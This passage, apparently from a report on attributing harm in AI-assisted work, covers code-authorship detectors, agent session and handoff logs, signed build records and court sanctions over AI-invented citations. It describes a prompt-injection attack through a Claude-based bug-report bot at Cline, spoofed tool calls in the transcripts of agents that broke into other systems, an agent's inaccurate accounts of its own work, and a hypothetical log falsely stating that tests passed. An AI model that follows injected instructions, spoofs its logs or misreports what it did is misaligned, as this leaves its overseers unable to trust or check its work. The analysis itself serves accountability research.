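*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) reports an audit of who did the work in 325 merged pull requests attributed to agents. The agent had made the substantive changes in 67% of them, an agent and a person had both contributed in 22%, and a person had done the work in 6%. The rest were unclear. The label "agent" was therefore incomplete or wrong for more than a quarter of these pull requests.

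Finding the AI-written parts of a file is even harder. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) give two reasons in *From Tokens to Files*. A single score for the whole file averages a few AI-written lines with everything around them. Also, a model that fills a gap in a person's code tends to copy that person's naming and layout, which makes its lines look less like AI output. Of the earlier detectors they trained, the strongest had an AUC of about 0.95 on files that a model wrote from scratch, but only 0.65 and 0.57 in two tests where a model had changed parts of a human-written file.

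The paper's own method uses two versions of a language model, one trained on AI-written files and the other on human-written ones, and compares the probability each gives to each small piece of code. It then combines the scores by line or block. On an outside collection of mixed code, its F1 for single lines was 62.5 out of 100. At the hotel, the method might mark some of the payment code as AI-written, but it could not show whether the coding agent or the reviewing agent wrote it.

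Code can also gain new contributors after it is merged. Rahman and colleagues followed 854,139 lines of code from 2,802 pull requests until the end of 2025. People made 87.7% of the later commits that modified agents' code. When an agent modified the code, it was nearly always the agent that had written it (85 times out of 88 for Devin's code). Edits by a second vendor's agent seem to have been rare in these projects. However, the researchers identified the modifier from the commit's author, so an agent working under a developer's name counted as a person. Including co-author trailers lowered the human share to 83.7%.

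Other choices of method changed the results much more. Agents made 5.7% of the later changes to Devin's code counting lines over the whole period, but 29.9% counting follow-up pull requests in the first week. The study mainly tested whether agents' code lasts as long as people's, using 88 versions of the analysis. Of the 22 versions that compared Devin's code with human code across projects, 15 showed Devin's code being modified sooner if every line counted as independent evidence, but only 3 did after allowing for the fact that lines in one project tend to change together. Experts for opposing sides could each pick a defensible method and reach different conclusions.

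An investigator who wants to know who last changed the payment code should follow the line itself through moves and renamed files, rather than follow it by its number. In a check by hand, following the line itself was right 99% of the time. Following it by number was right about only 36% of the modifications it reported, because a line's number changes whenever somebody inserts text above it.

### In an inquiry and in court

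In an internal inquiry, a detector is useful for deciding where to look first. With the detector in the example, the hotel could examine 135 commits instead of 1,000 and still find 90 of the 100 that agents made. It could then question the people named on those commits and check whether they had used an agent. If other evidence, such as a bill for agent use that afternoon, had already made it as likely as not that an agent made a particular commit, a flag would raise the odds to 18 to 1. This holds only if the other evidence is independent of the flag. A manager who suspected a commit because its message was long should not count a flag based on that length as confirmation.

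A flag alone is not a good reason to discipline anyone. Horikawa and colleagues describe a dispute in which the maintainer of a media player closed a pull request that added 8,770 lines because they thought it was probably AI-generated. Over 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment, but the contributor said they had used AI only for autocompletion. The commits had no label, and the available evidence does not show who was right.

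Civil courts commonly ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. A flag from the invented detector would meet that standard, with odds of 2 to 1 that it is right, if it were the only evidence and the court accepted the error rates. A flag from the best detector in *Agent or Human?* would have a one-in-three chance of being right, so it would fail. Anyone relying on a flag should also have to show that the error rates hold for the project, month and agent version in question, which would be difficult without labelled commits from the same period.

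A claim against a vendor would need more than the flag, which shows only that some agent was involved. AgenTag can name a specific agent, and identifying the right one would be easier if the hotel knew that its staff used only two. But the match would still depend mostly on prose, which is easy to imitate. A developer who wanted to blame Copilot could start a pull request with a commit called "Initial plan". A stylistic match could reasonably support a vendor's own records of the session, but it would be weak evidence without them.

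## Audit logs and signed build records

The vendors whose agents worked on the hotel's booking code may have kept session records. Unlike a commit, a session record can contain the request an agent received, the commands it ran and the attempts it threw away. Its value as evidence depends on what the vendor recorded, who has controlled the record since, and whether it covers any handoff of work from one agent to another.

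### What a handoff record contains

Two agents can each have a complete log and still leave it unclear what passed between them. In a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, Anita Srinivasan proposes that regulators require companies to log every such handoff. Each entry would name the agent that acted and the developer that built it, and include the instructions it received and the output it produced. With a few more fields, an entry for the hotel might look like this:

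```
Handoff:      412
Time:         2026-11-12 10:44:19 UTC
From:         Example Agent 4.2 (vendor.example)
Model:        requested "large"; ran "large-2026-11-01"
Acting for:   Dana Reyes; may edit booking code, may not publish
Instruction:  "Let guests move a booking to new dates"
Inputs:       booking code at commit 5e20c1d
Actions:      edited 2 files; ran 41 tests, all passed
To:           Review Agent 1.9 (reviewer.example)
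Passed on:    commit 2b9d4e1; "check style and test results"
Approved by:  no one yet
Previous:     hash of entry 411
```

After the double charges, the "Passed on" line would probably matter most. The coding agent asked the reviewer to check style and test results, and nobody asked it what would happen to money a guest had already paid. Without that line, each vendor could argue that the other's agent should have noticed.

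The two model names come from a format proposed by Kainan and Hershman (2026) in *Agentic process evidence*. It has separate fields for the model a user requested and the one that ran, which can differ when a vendor chooses between models automatically. They also point out that the commit often doesn't exist when the work starts. The commit's hash may also change after the agent makes it. When Tom adds Dana's change to the shared code under his own name, the commit gets a new hash, so somebody has to record that the old and new commits contain the same work.

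Srinivasan's main argument for compulsory logging is that, without these records, a claimant would find it nearly impossible to show which agent caused the harm, and a court would have no basis for dividing the fault. The argument is strongest where a coordinating agent picks other companies' agents while it works, because no person chose the combination and the deployer may not know which agents took part.

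The hotel chain is in a better position, because it chose both agents and could have made logs a condition of purchase. But it can't bargain with a vendor it has never heard of, and neither can its guests. A vendor also has some reason to record little if the log might later be used as evidence against it.

### Session logs

The simplest source for a handoff record is each agent's session log. The harness, the software that connects a model to files and tools, can record the prompt, each command with its result, and the reply as they happen. In Kainan and Hershman's format, every event has an identifier and a timestamp.

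In commits from Copilot's cloud-based agent, GitHub includes a trailer called "Agent-Logs-Url" that links to the agent's log. An investigator who traced a faulty line to one of these commits could open the log and read what the agent did, unless a squash merge had removed the trailer. GitHub describes the link as permanent, but its announcement doesn't give a retention period for the logs.

*Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) shows how much a commit history leaves out. Claude models wrote all the code for a 21,000-line tool over several weeks, and Leith kept every transcript. The project took 25 sessions, 678 user instructions and 210 commits. Leith could use the transcripts to trace a block of code to the instruction or discovery that led to it. In 14.3% of the cases where Claude generated code, tests caught a real error before any commit, and none of those errors appear in the Git history.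 If the hotel's agent had written a refund step and then deleted it because a test failed, only the session log would show this.

The log also contains the agent's explanations, which deserve less trust. Leith found that Claude was right 94.3% of the time when it reported or verified a fact, 89.3% when it diagnosed the cause of a problem, and 79.4% when it proposed a design fix. Roughly one response in four or five contained at least one inaccuracy. These figures come from one project and one vendor's models, so they may not hold elsewhere. Still, if the hotel's agent were asked why it left out the refund, its answer would be weaker evidence than the commands it ran.

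Even the commands may be unreliable if the agent can influence the record. Kainan and Hershman cite an independent review of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The review found spoofed tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A program that copied those transcripts exactly would have copied the spoofed calls. Kainan and Hershman therefore recommend keeping the logs where the agent can't reach them.

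A team can also keep its own copy of the log. Bhave, Simon and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability*, set rules for a program that simulates how tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, moves through fusion equipment. The program follows a nuclear industry quality standard that requires traceable work. Contributors must disclose what AI did in each contribution and keep a readable log of the interactions in the code repository. Automatic checks before each commit look for missing information, and a person must review the work independently.

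This protects the team against a vendor deleting its logs. But a log short enough to read may omit the decision that later causes trouble, particularly if an agent wrote the log as a summary and didn't rate the decision as important. Bhave and colleagues expect developers to use AI tools to reconstruct roughly how the code came about. An investigator should treat this reconstruction as a hypothesis and look for the original transcript.

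### Following a task across companies

Logs are hard to combine when each vendor uses its own format and names. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, provides a common way to trace a task through several programs. The first program gives the task a trace identifier. Each piece of work is recorded as a "span" with its own identifier, its start and end times, and the identifier of the span that started it. When one program calls another, it passes the identifiers along. Anyone who collects the spans can arrange them into a tree.

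For the hotel, the tree would start with Dana's request and branch into the coding agent's session, the review and the build. According to Srinivasan, OpenTelemetry has published conventions for recording agents' actions, tool calls and decision points in this way. The conventions only help if every company adopts them. If the reviewing vendor dropped the identifier or kept no spans, the tree would have a gap at the handoff, the step the hotel would most want to examine.

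A span can also give the wrong name for an agent, much as a commit can give the wrong author. To prevent this, a trusted issuer could give each agent a credential, preferably a short-lived one, for the system receiving the work to check. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, with agent identity and authentication as a core research priority. Its concept paper discusses how existing identity standards could work for agents.

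Srinivasan argues that without verified identity, even perfect logging can't connect a harmful action to the responsible developer. This is a little too strong for a company like the hotel, which has invoices from both vendors, but it is more convincing for agents that other agents have hired. A verified identity could show that Vendor A's agent sent a message, but not whether a stranger had slipped instructions into something the agent read beforehand.

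### Signed build records

Logs and traces describe how people and agents produced the code. An attestation covers a later step, in which a build system turns the code into the package that users install. For the hotel, this would work roughly as follows:

1. The build system notes which commit it is building from. When it has finished, it calculates a hash of the package, also called a digest.
2. It puts the digest into a statement. in-toto, a framework for recording the steps in making software, defines the statement's form: the thing described, the type of claim, and the claim itself.
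3. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specifies what a claim about a build should contain, including the source code and the system that built it.
4. The build system signs the statement. With Sigstore, it can use a short-lived key tied to an identity it already has, and Sigstore records the signature in a public log.
5. Anyone installing the package can calculate its digest again, check the signature, and see whether the source and the build system are the expected ones.

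If all of this worked, the hotel would have a valid attestation for code that charged its guests twice. The attestation would rule out some explanations, such as someone altering the package after the build. It would not identify the agents, because build provenance starts from a commit and does not cover how anyone wrote it.

Kainan and Hershman propose adding that missing part. For each commit, a program would sign a statement containing the digests of all the session logs that contributed to it and the name of an accountable person. That person's name is required, but the names of the models and reviewers are optional, so the hotel could have a valid statement that omitted the model and didn't show whether anybody had reviewed the code. Both authors work for JFrog, which sells software for storing and checking packages, and they report no results from using the design.

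### How chained hashes expose tampering

A log is more useful in a dispute if its owner can't quietly rewrite it. One way to arrange this is to calculate each entry's hash from the entry and the hash before it, as Git does with commits:

*hash of entry n = H(hash of entry n − 1, entry n)*

Here H is a function that turns any input into a short number. As a toy example, let H multiply the previous hash by 7 and add a number that represents the new entry. Suppose the hotel's log has three entries, represented by 12, 45 and 30, and starts from a hash of 0. The hashes are then:

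| Entry | Original log | After changing entry 2 from 45 to 44 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7 × 0 + 12 = 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 7 × 12 + 45 = 129 | 7 × 12 + 44 = 128 |
| 3 | 7 × 129 + 30 = 933 | 7 × 128 + 30 = 926 |

If the hotel had saved the last hash, 933, it would know that somebody had changed the log. With this toy function, a forger could hide the change by also altering entry 3 from 30 to 37, which brings the last hash back to 933. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, and nobody knows a practical way to find an offsetting change for them.

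The hotel does need a copy of the hash that the log's owner can't alter. A vendor that controls the only copy can change an entry and recalculate the hashes from that point on. It can also delete the last few entries, and the remaining chain will still pass verification. Publishing the latest hash at regular intervals, or sending it to the customer, makes both kinds of tampering detectable. Kainan and Hershman's signed statements have a similar weakness, since a signature exposes edits but doesn't stop someone from deleting the whole statement.

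As with a signed commit, none of this shows that an entry was true. If the coding agent's log contains "ran 41 tests, all passed" when the agent ran none, the hash protects the false entry as well as it would a true one. An investigator still has to check the entry against another record, such as the test system's own log.

### The unauthorised Cline release

The company Cline distributes the command-line program for its open-source coding agent, also called Cline, through npm, a registry of JavaScript packages. On 17 February 2026, somebody used a stolen publishing token, which works like a password, to upload version 2.3.0, which reached thousands of computers. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the only change was a script that installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, on the user's computer. Running `blame` on Cline's code would not have shown who added the script, because the uploader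 put it straight into the package without a normal commit.

The vulnerability dated from December 2025, when Cline set up an automated program to sort incoming bug reports. The program ran on GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI automation service, and used Anthropic's Claude to read the reports. Anyone with a GitHub account could submit a report, and Claude had permission to run commands. An outsider could therefore hide instructions for Claude in a report, a technique called prompt injection, as a first step towards obtaining Cline's publishing credentials.

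Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the problem on 1 January. Cline did nothing about it until Khan published the details on 9 February. Cline then removed the program within half an hour and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm token, so the exposed one still worked eight days later.

Cline accepted responsibility for these mistakes. It wrote "We failed to rotate the NPM token" and acknowledged that it had not addressed Khan's report. It also said that npm's token management page had shown no active tokens for the company, which partly explains why Cline didn't rotate the token. It described Claude's permissions as Cline's own configuration. Accepting responsibility seems fair, since Cline had decided to let strangers' text reach an agent that could run commands, and had more than a month's warning.

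The parties are still hard to sort into culprits and victims. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* lists Anthropic among the alleged developers of the AI involved and Cline as a deployer, but it also lists Cline among those harmed. It includes GitHub Actions and npm among the implicated systems. The entry describes the route through Claude as reported, and a log of the bug-sorting sessions would be the natural place to check whether this attacker had used that route.

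The missing attestation helped expose the release but didn't stop people from installing it. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, says that the security firm StepSecurity flagged the package 14 minutes after its release. The package had no provenance attestation, and an ordinary user account had published it instead of Cline's automatic system. Cline replaced it about eight hours after release, by which time users had downloaded it roughly 4,000 times.

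*Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) compares npm's records for Cline version 2.3.0, the unauthorised release, with those for a recent test build. Only the test build had SLSA provenance. Both were signed with the same npm key, so a user who checked only for a signature would have found one on the unauthorised release too. Plate, who writes for the security firm Endor Labs, adds that Cline had apparently left token-based publishing switched on after setting up the safer automatic method, so npm accepted the upload.

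It is less clear how unusual the missing attestation was. Likhith says all earlier legitimate releases had used the automatic method. But The Hacker News (2026) reports that Cline updated its publishing to support that method after the incident, which would be odd if every release had already used it. Plate's comparison shows that the method was used only for the test build. If Cline had published its ordinary releases with a token, they would normally have lacked an attestation, and a rule against packages without one would also have blocked the genuine versions.

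StepSecurity and Endor Labs sell tools that look for such anomalies, and both also noticed the new installation script, which was suspicious in itself. Most users had no such tool. Plate thinks developers could check attestations for the packages they choose directly, but not for the hundreds or thousands of others that those packages depend on, unless npm and similar programs do it automatically.

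An attestation could also have failed if the attack had been slightly different. Cline's account describes how an intruder could have run code inside its release system. The intruder might then have been able to publish an altered package with a valid attestation, because Cline's own system would have built it.

The damage seems to have been small. Likhith warned that OpenClaw could give an attacker lasting access to a computer, but Plate found that the script did not start OpenClaw's background service and thought the attack looked more like a prank.

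### Who has the logs, and for how long

After an accident, the vendor that may have to pay often has the best evidence. A court may be able to order the vendor to hand over a log, but not if the vendor has already deleted it. Some faults take a long time to appear. For example, if the hotel's code charged guests twice only when they moved a booking into the next calendar year, months might pass after the agent's session before anyone noticed.

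Keeping everything forever would cause other problems, because a session log can contain whatever the agent read, including guests' names, passwords and confidential code. The hotel could keep the log private and share only its hash. But if the hotel later removed a guest's name to comply with privacy law, the hash would no longer match, and an outsider couldn't easily tell the deletion from tampering. Hashing each entry separately would at least limit the doubt to the entries that had changed.

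The EU AI Act will require logging only for systems it classes as high-risk. Under *Article 12*, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records should help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use. Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers (roughly, the vendors) to keep the logs they control for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers.

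The appliedAI Institute notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. Article 12 does set a minimum for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Logs from these systems must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

These duties do not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days earlier, postponed them. Under the amended EU AI Act's *Article 113*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The stated reason is that technical standards and national arrangements were late, which made compliance harder than expected.

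Even then, the hotel's agents would probably fall outside the rules. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview includes safety systems for transport and software for sorting job applications among its examples of high-risk uses, and changing hotel bookings is not much like any of them. If the chain used the same agents to write software that ranked job applicants, that software would probably need logs. But the logs would mainly cover how the software treated applicants, and might not show which agent had written a faulty line of code.

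*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions do not satisfy Article 12 where people and AI share high-risk work, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. Handoff records would cover much of what those logs miss. But Article 12 doesn't mention delegation, so until a standard or a court decides otherwise, a provider could reasonably argue that ordinary system logs are enough.

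## Reports and legal filings written with several AI tools

A company can ask for handoff records when agents share a coding task. People who write documents with AI seldom have such records, and a document often passes through more programs than code does.

Suppose Dana has to write a report on the double charges for the hotel's board. She asks a chatbot for an outline and emails it to Tom. He copies the useful parts into Word, where a different AI tool rewrites them. A consultant sends back a marked-up copy under a new file name, and Dana exports the result as a PDF. Programmers using Git would record their changes in one shared history, but here each program keeps its own history, if it keeps one at all, and none of those histories records the copying between programs.

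Documents also have no equivalent of a software test suite, so a false citation stays in a report until somebody looks up the source.

### What Word, Google Docs and content credentials record

Microsoft's Copilot can edit a Word document directly. According to Microsoft's *Edit with Copilot in Word*, Word marks these insertions and deletions only if Track Changes is on. Otherwise, the user has to look at earlier saved versions to see what Copilot changed. Copilot may also delete a comment when it rewrites the paragraph the comment is attached to, so a request to check a source could be lost.

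According to those instructions, Copilot cannot turn on Track Changes itself. In April, Hendrich (2026) announced in *Copilot in Word* that it now could, and promoted the feature to lawyers and compliance staff as a way to make edits "auditable". Microsoft expected to finish the general release by early July. Tracking helps, but it is still optional, and the marks disappear once somebody accepts the changes, as people normally do before sending a document out. Microsoft does not specify in the instructions or the announcement whether a tracked edit has Copilot's name on it or the user's. The Decoder reported that Anthropic had released a similar Word plugin for Claude a few days before the April announcement, so one file can easily contain edits by two vendors' AI.

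Google Docs saves versions automatically and shows which account made each edit. Text that Dana pastes from a chatbot appears under her name, as pasted code does in Git. If she downloads the document as a Word file, the file doesn't include the version history.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe and Microsoft, publishes a standard for content credentials, which are signed records of a file's history that are meant to stay attached to the file. Programs that support the standard add a credential that can list actions such as creation and editing, name the program that performed them, and mark content as AI-generated. Like a build attestation, the credential includes a hash that exposes unrecorded changes. The standard is best known for photographs and video, but it also covers PDFs. It would help Dana's board only if every program used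 on the file supported it, and someone who copies a paragraph out of the file does not copy the credential with it.

### Lacey v. State Farm

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance case in California, a brief prepared with three AI tools passed between two law firms without anyone checking all its citations. The court had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as special master to handle part of the case, and he was considering a dispute over which documents the insurer could keep private. His 2025 order, filed in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California with the lawyers' sworn statements attached, shows how the brief was handled almost hour by hour.

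On 7 April 2025 Wilner asked both sides for extra briefs. Ellis George and K&L Gates represented the plaintiff, Jackie Lacey. Trent Copeland, a partner at Ellis George, was preparing for a trial, so on 9 April he sent K&L Gates an outline. He had researched it with CoCounsel and Westlaw Precision, both products of the legal publisher Thomson Reuters, and with Google's Gemini. He didn't mention using AI, and nobody at K&L Gates asked whether he had. An associate there turned the outline into a brief, and lawyers at both firms revised it over the weekend. On 13 April Copeland approved the brief and took on finalising and filing it.

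| Who | Contribution | Citations checked before filing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copeland, Ellis George | Wrote the outline, approved the brief | None from the outline |
| Associate, K&L Gates | Drafted the brief | Those the associate had found on Westlaw, but none from the outline |
| Partner, K&L Gates | Commented on the argument | None |

The K&L Gates partner assumed that Ellis George would check the citations before filing, and Copeland assumed that the people drafting the brief would. The associate, who used to work at Ellis George, believed that someone had already checked Copeland's citations.

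Wilner received the brief at about noon on 14 April. A quotation attributed to *National Steel Products* strongly supported Lacey's position, so he looked up the decision and found that the quotation wasn't in it. He could not find another case, *Booth v. Allstate*. He emailed the lawyers at about four o'clock. At roughly the same time, a second version arrived. It was supposed to differ only in the placement of some screenshots, but it had garbled typing inside the false quotation. A third version, which came at about six, corrected the two errors Wilner had mentioned and left about half a dozen others. In the covering email, the associate described the two errors as "inadvertently included" and didn't mention AI.

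The lawyers disclosed the AI use only after Wilner ordered them to explain themselves under oath. By his count, about nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited authorities did not exist.

Even then, parts of the brief's history remained unclear. Copeland wrote that his side had been working from multiple drafts, and he could not say with certainty how the *National Steel* passage had changed between versions. According to Wilner's order, K&L Gates resubmitted the brief, but the K&L Gates partner swore that Copeland had filed the corrected version. A single shared version history might have cleared up both points. Copeland was also unsure whether one of the tools had given him false information or he had copied it down wrongly, and a version history would not have resolved that.

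In its defence, Ellis George pointed out that Copeland had not meant the outline as a guide and was not the main drafter. K&L Gates argued that it blocked its lawyers from using AI tools without training, had not known about Copeland's research, and had neither signed nor filed the brief. Wilner accepted that K&L Gates had not known, but sanctioned both firms. He faulted the undisclosed use of AI, the failure to check the citations, and, "perhaps most egregiously", the resubmission, because the lawyers had been warned by then.

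Wilner concluded that, together, these failures were reckless and had the improper purpose of trying to influence his analysis, which made them "tantamount to bad faith". Every brief tries to influence its reader, so his conclusion seems to have rested mainly on the recklessness. The lawyers also argued that their statements of the law were broadly correct and that State Farm, which filed its own brief the same day, had not relied on the false citations. This did not persuade Wilner, who had nearly put the invented cases into an order of his own.

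Wilner struck Lacey's briefs and refused the further disclosure she had asked for. He also ordered the two firms to pay State Farm $31,100, with $26,100 for the special master's fees and $5,000 towards its legal costs. The firms were jointly and severally liable, meaning State Farm could collect the whole sum from either one. Wilner did not divide the sum between them, so the order doesn't establish which firm was more at fault. He called the episode a "collective debacle" and did not penalise any individual lawyer. Lacey lost the motion even though Wilner considered her blameless.

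### What a signature vouches for

Deciding who is responsible for a filing is easier in most US federal cases, because somebody has to sign it. Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11, anyone who presents a filing to the court certifies several things about it, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". As *Ledoux v. Outliers* (2026) sets out, the legal arguments must be based on existing law or a serious argument for changing it, and the factual claims must have supporting evidence or be likely to get it.

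The rule makes no exception for passages that a colleague, a client or a program wrote, so a signer vouches for the whole document, much as a company may ask a human approver to answer for an agent's code. But the signer vouches only that they made a reasonable check, not that every word is true.

In a case involving the company Lexos, five lawyers' names were on the signature blocks of filings with false citations. According to Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief*, the judge accepted that only one of them had used ChatGPT and that the others did not know. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas still found that all five had violated Rule 11 by signing, though it released one of them from further sanctions.

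A lawyer can't shift responsibility to the client either. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) describes an Oregon dispute over a family winery in which three briefs contained 15 invented cases and eight invented quotations. One of the clients may have helped generate them with an unidentified tool. The court sanctioned the lawyers, who had taken no steps to verify the citations.

Judges consider what each signer could have done. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge found that three lawyers had violated professional rules but fined only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway.

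In another Delaware case, *Leiske v. Kidd*, the court penalized the lawyer and not his firm, the reverse of Wilner's approach. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the lawyer learned that quotations in his brief did not exist, and filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. According to Brinsa, the court ordered him to pay $2,500 himself.

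### Lawyers who blamed their tools

In 2025, a lawyer named Ellis told Judge Amit Mehta in Washington that he suspected Grammarly and ProWritingAid, two programs that correct and rephrase text, of inserting errors into his brief. Law360's *Atty Sanctioned For 'Reckless' AI Use In DC FCA Case* reports that some of these appeared to be quotation marks around passages he had meant as paraphrases, and that he thought a third tool, Lexis+ AI, had failed to catch the errors. A program that corrects punctuation could plausibly add such marks, but all nine of the brief's citations were wrong, according to National Law Review's *More Sanctions + Inquiries Against Lawyers + Judges for Cite Hallucinations* (2025). Mehta called the conduct reckless because Ellis had not verified the citations, and ordered him to pay the other side's fees and costs.

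In a similar case from 2026, the lawyer Heather Hersh alone signed a reply brief on appeal. The court listed 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements in it. Hersh first blamed "publicly available versions of the cases". When the judges asked about AI, she said she had used it only to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs. She said the false quotations came from "paraphrased summaries" that she had mistaken for the courts' own words.

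In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) describes how the judges tested this explanation. Of the sources Hersh named, Google Scholar has no case summaries, and two were generative AI products. The judges read the summaries on the other three, all free sites, and found none of the quotations. Hersh's brief also misstated facts from the case's own record, once by misquoting the opponent's brief, and public summaries of older cases could not explain those errors. The court concluded that AI had drafted much of the brief, if not all of it, and fined her $2,500. It said it would probably have been more lenient if she had been forthcoming.

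The same court had earlier considered requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output, but decided that existing rules were enough. In Hersh's case, it relied on its power to discipline lawyers who appear before it, and did not need to know which AI tool had written which sentence.

In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), Rudy Renfer, a lawyer for the US government, first told the court that he had filed an unfinished draft by mistake. Under oath, he said that he had saved another document over his draft, panicked, used AI to catch up, and failed to check the result. The judge, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina, held that a lawyer is responsible for the authorities in a brief "regardless of how they came to appear". Renfer had already lost his job, so the judge limited the sanction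 to a public reprimand.

The judge also pointed out a gap in Rule 11. The rule requires a lawyer to certify the legal arguments, and Renfer's were valid even though his quotations were false. The judge therefore relied on the court's inherent authority to punish abuse of its process. Other courts have used Rule 11 for similar errors, so its signature requirement is perhaps best understood as one of several ways to hold the same person responsible.

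A lawyer who admits an error quickly may avoid sanctions. In *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc*, a patent case, a lawyer drafted a brief with the AI system Strongsuit, then edited it by jumping from section to section and missed a page. That page contained an argument for a meaning of the patent's terms that differed from his client's position. He reported the mistake to the other side and then to the court. In August 2026, Judge Choe-Groves imposed no sanction, although the opponents had spent time answering arguments that both sides then withdrew.

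### Which tool failed, and what its vendor owes

These decisions contain very little information about the tools. Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-generated errors, which has a column for the tool used. Of the 50 most recent entries in early May 2026, 46 named no tool, and one of the other four listed "Claude or ChatGPT". The database had 2,184 cases by 10 October, according to Vaquill AI (2026).

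Courts have little reason to find out which AI program introduced an error into a filing. A sanctions hearing is about whether the people who filed the document checked it properly, which they had to do whichever program wrote it. The vendor is usually not a party, so the judge does not need to decide whether its product was defective or what it had promised its customers.

Paying more for a specialist product doesn't seem to change this. *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (Law360, 2026) attributes the eight false citations in a Pennsylvania motion to one of the "most premier and frequently utilized legal research tools", but the lawyer still had to pay the sanction. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026) described the eight problems more broadly than the headline does, saying that the authorities did not support the point, came from the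 wrong jurisdiction or contained inaccurate quotations.

A lawyer who wanted the money back from a vendor would need to bring a separate claim and show that the vendor's tool produced the error. Copeland would have struggled to show this because he had used three tools from two vendors and could not rule out his own mistake in copying. The outline he gave Wilner showed what he had sent to K&L Gates, but he would have needed the original searches and answers to link a particular false case to Gemini or CoCounsel.

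### Deloitte's refund

No equivalent of Rule 11 applies to a consultant's report, so the client relies on the contract and on the consultant's wish to keep the client's business. In July 2025, Deloitte Australia completed a report for Australia's employment department on the Targeted Compliance Framework, a system for penalising welfare recipients who don't meet their job-search obligations. The report cited academic papers that do not exist and contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment, as Paoli (2025) reported in Fortune.

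A welfare academic noticed the errors and contacted a journalist. When the journalist's questions reached the department, its deputy secretary, Tania Rishniw, demanded an answer from Deloitte by the end of the day. According to CFO Dive, Deloitte eventually refunded a little over A$97,000, about 22% of a contract originally worth some A$440,000.

Deloitte disclosed in a corrected version of the report that it had used an OpenAI model through Microsoft's Azure service. The disclosure does not show whether the model invented all the false references or a person introduced some of them. In its apology to the department, Deloitte (2025) did not mention AI but took responsibility for failing to follow "appropriate review and oversight processes".

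## Finding which change caused the harm and dividing it

A list of the people and AI models that worked on a work product does not show which of their changes caused the harm. This is easier to find out for code than for a report, because an engineer can rebuild an old version, run it and see whether it fails. If several changes contributed, somebody also has to divide the loss among the parties who made them. Formulas exist for this, but they depend on a prior judgement about what each party ought to have done.

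### Searching the history

The quickest tool is `git blame`, which lists the last editor of each line. That editor may have had nothing to do with the mistake, as with the hotel's formatting program. If CI automation reformats a project after every merge, `git blame` can attribute most of the lines to the automation.

Another Git command, `git bisect`, looks for a change in behaviour instead. Suppose the hotel has added 1,000 commits since the last version that charged guests correctly. An engineer writes a test that moves a booking and counts the payments, then runs it on the commit halfway through. The result shows whether the fault was already there or came later, so each run halves the number of suspect commits. About ten runs are enough to find the first version that fails. The formatter's commit behaves like the one before it, so the search won't identify it as the source of the fault.

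This only works if the engineer can reproduce the fault and the old versions still run. The search can also stop at the commit that exposed a mistake instead of the one that introduced it. If the agent's payment code had gone unused for a month until Tom switched on the "change dates" button, the first failing version would be Tom's.

Researchers who study large numbers of faults mostly use SZZ, an algorithm that Jacek Śliwerski, Thomas Zimmermann and Andreas Zeller published in 2005. SZZ finds a commit whose message cites a bug report and treats it as a fix. It then runs `blame` on the version just before the fix to find the commits that last changed the lines the fix deleted or replaced. Those commits are the suspected causes of the fault.

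Using `blame` makes the formatter a suspect again. Later versions of SZZ try to filter out changes that don't affect what the program does, and some also narrow the list to one commit. *AgenticSZZ* (2026) explains that R-SZZ chooses the most recent suspect and L-SZZ chooses the one that changed the most lines. Either rule would be likely to choose a big formatting commit that got past the filters.

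The basic SZZ method has no line to trace when a repair only adds lines. The obvious repair at the hotel, for example, is to insert a refund before the second payment, which deletes nothing. SZZ also fails when the mistake and the repair are in different files. *AgentSZZ* (2026) estimates that nearly a quarter of the commits that introduce faults cannot be found with `blame` for reasons like these.

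Two decades of refinements had added only 5 to 10 percentage points to the original algorithm's F1 score on the five datasets in *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (2026). AgentSZZ, which lets an AI agent explore the repository instead of following fixed steps, improved on earlier methods based on language models by up to 27.2%.

### Two correct edits that fail together

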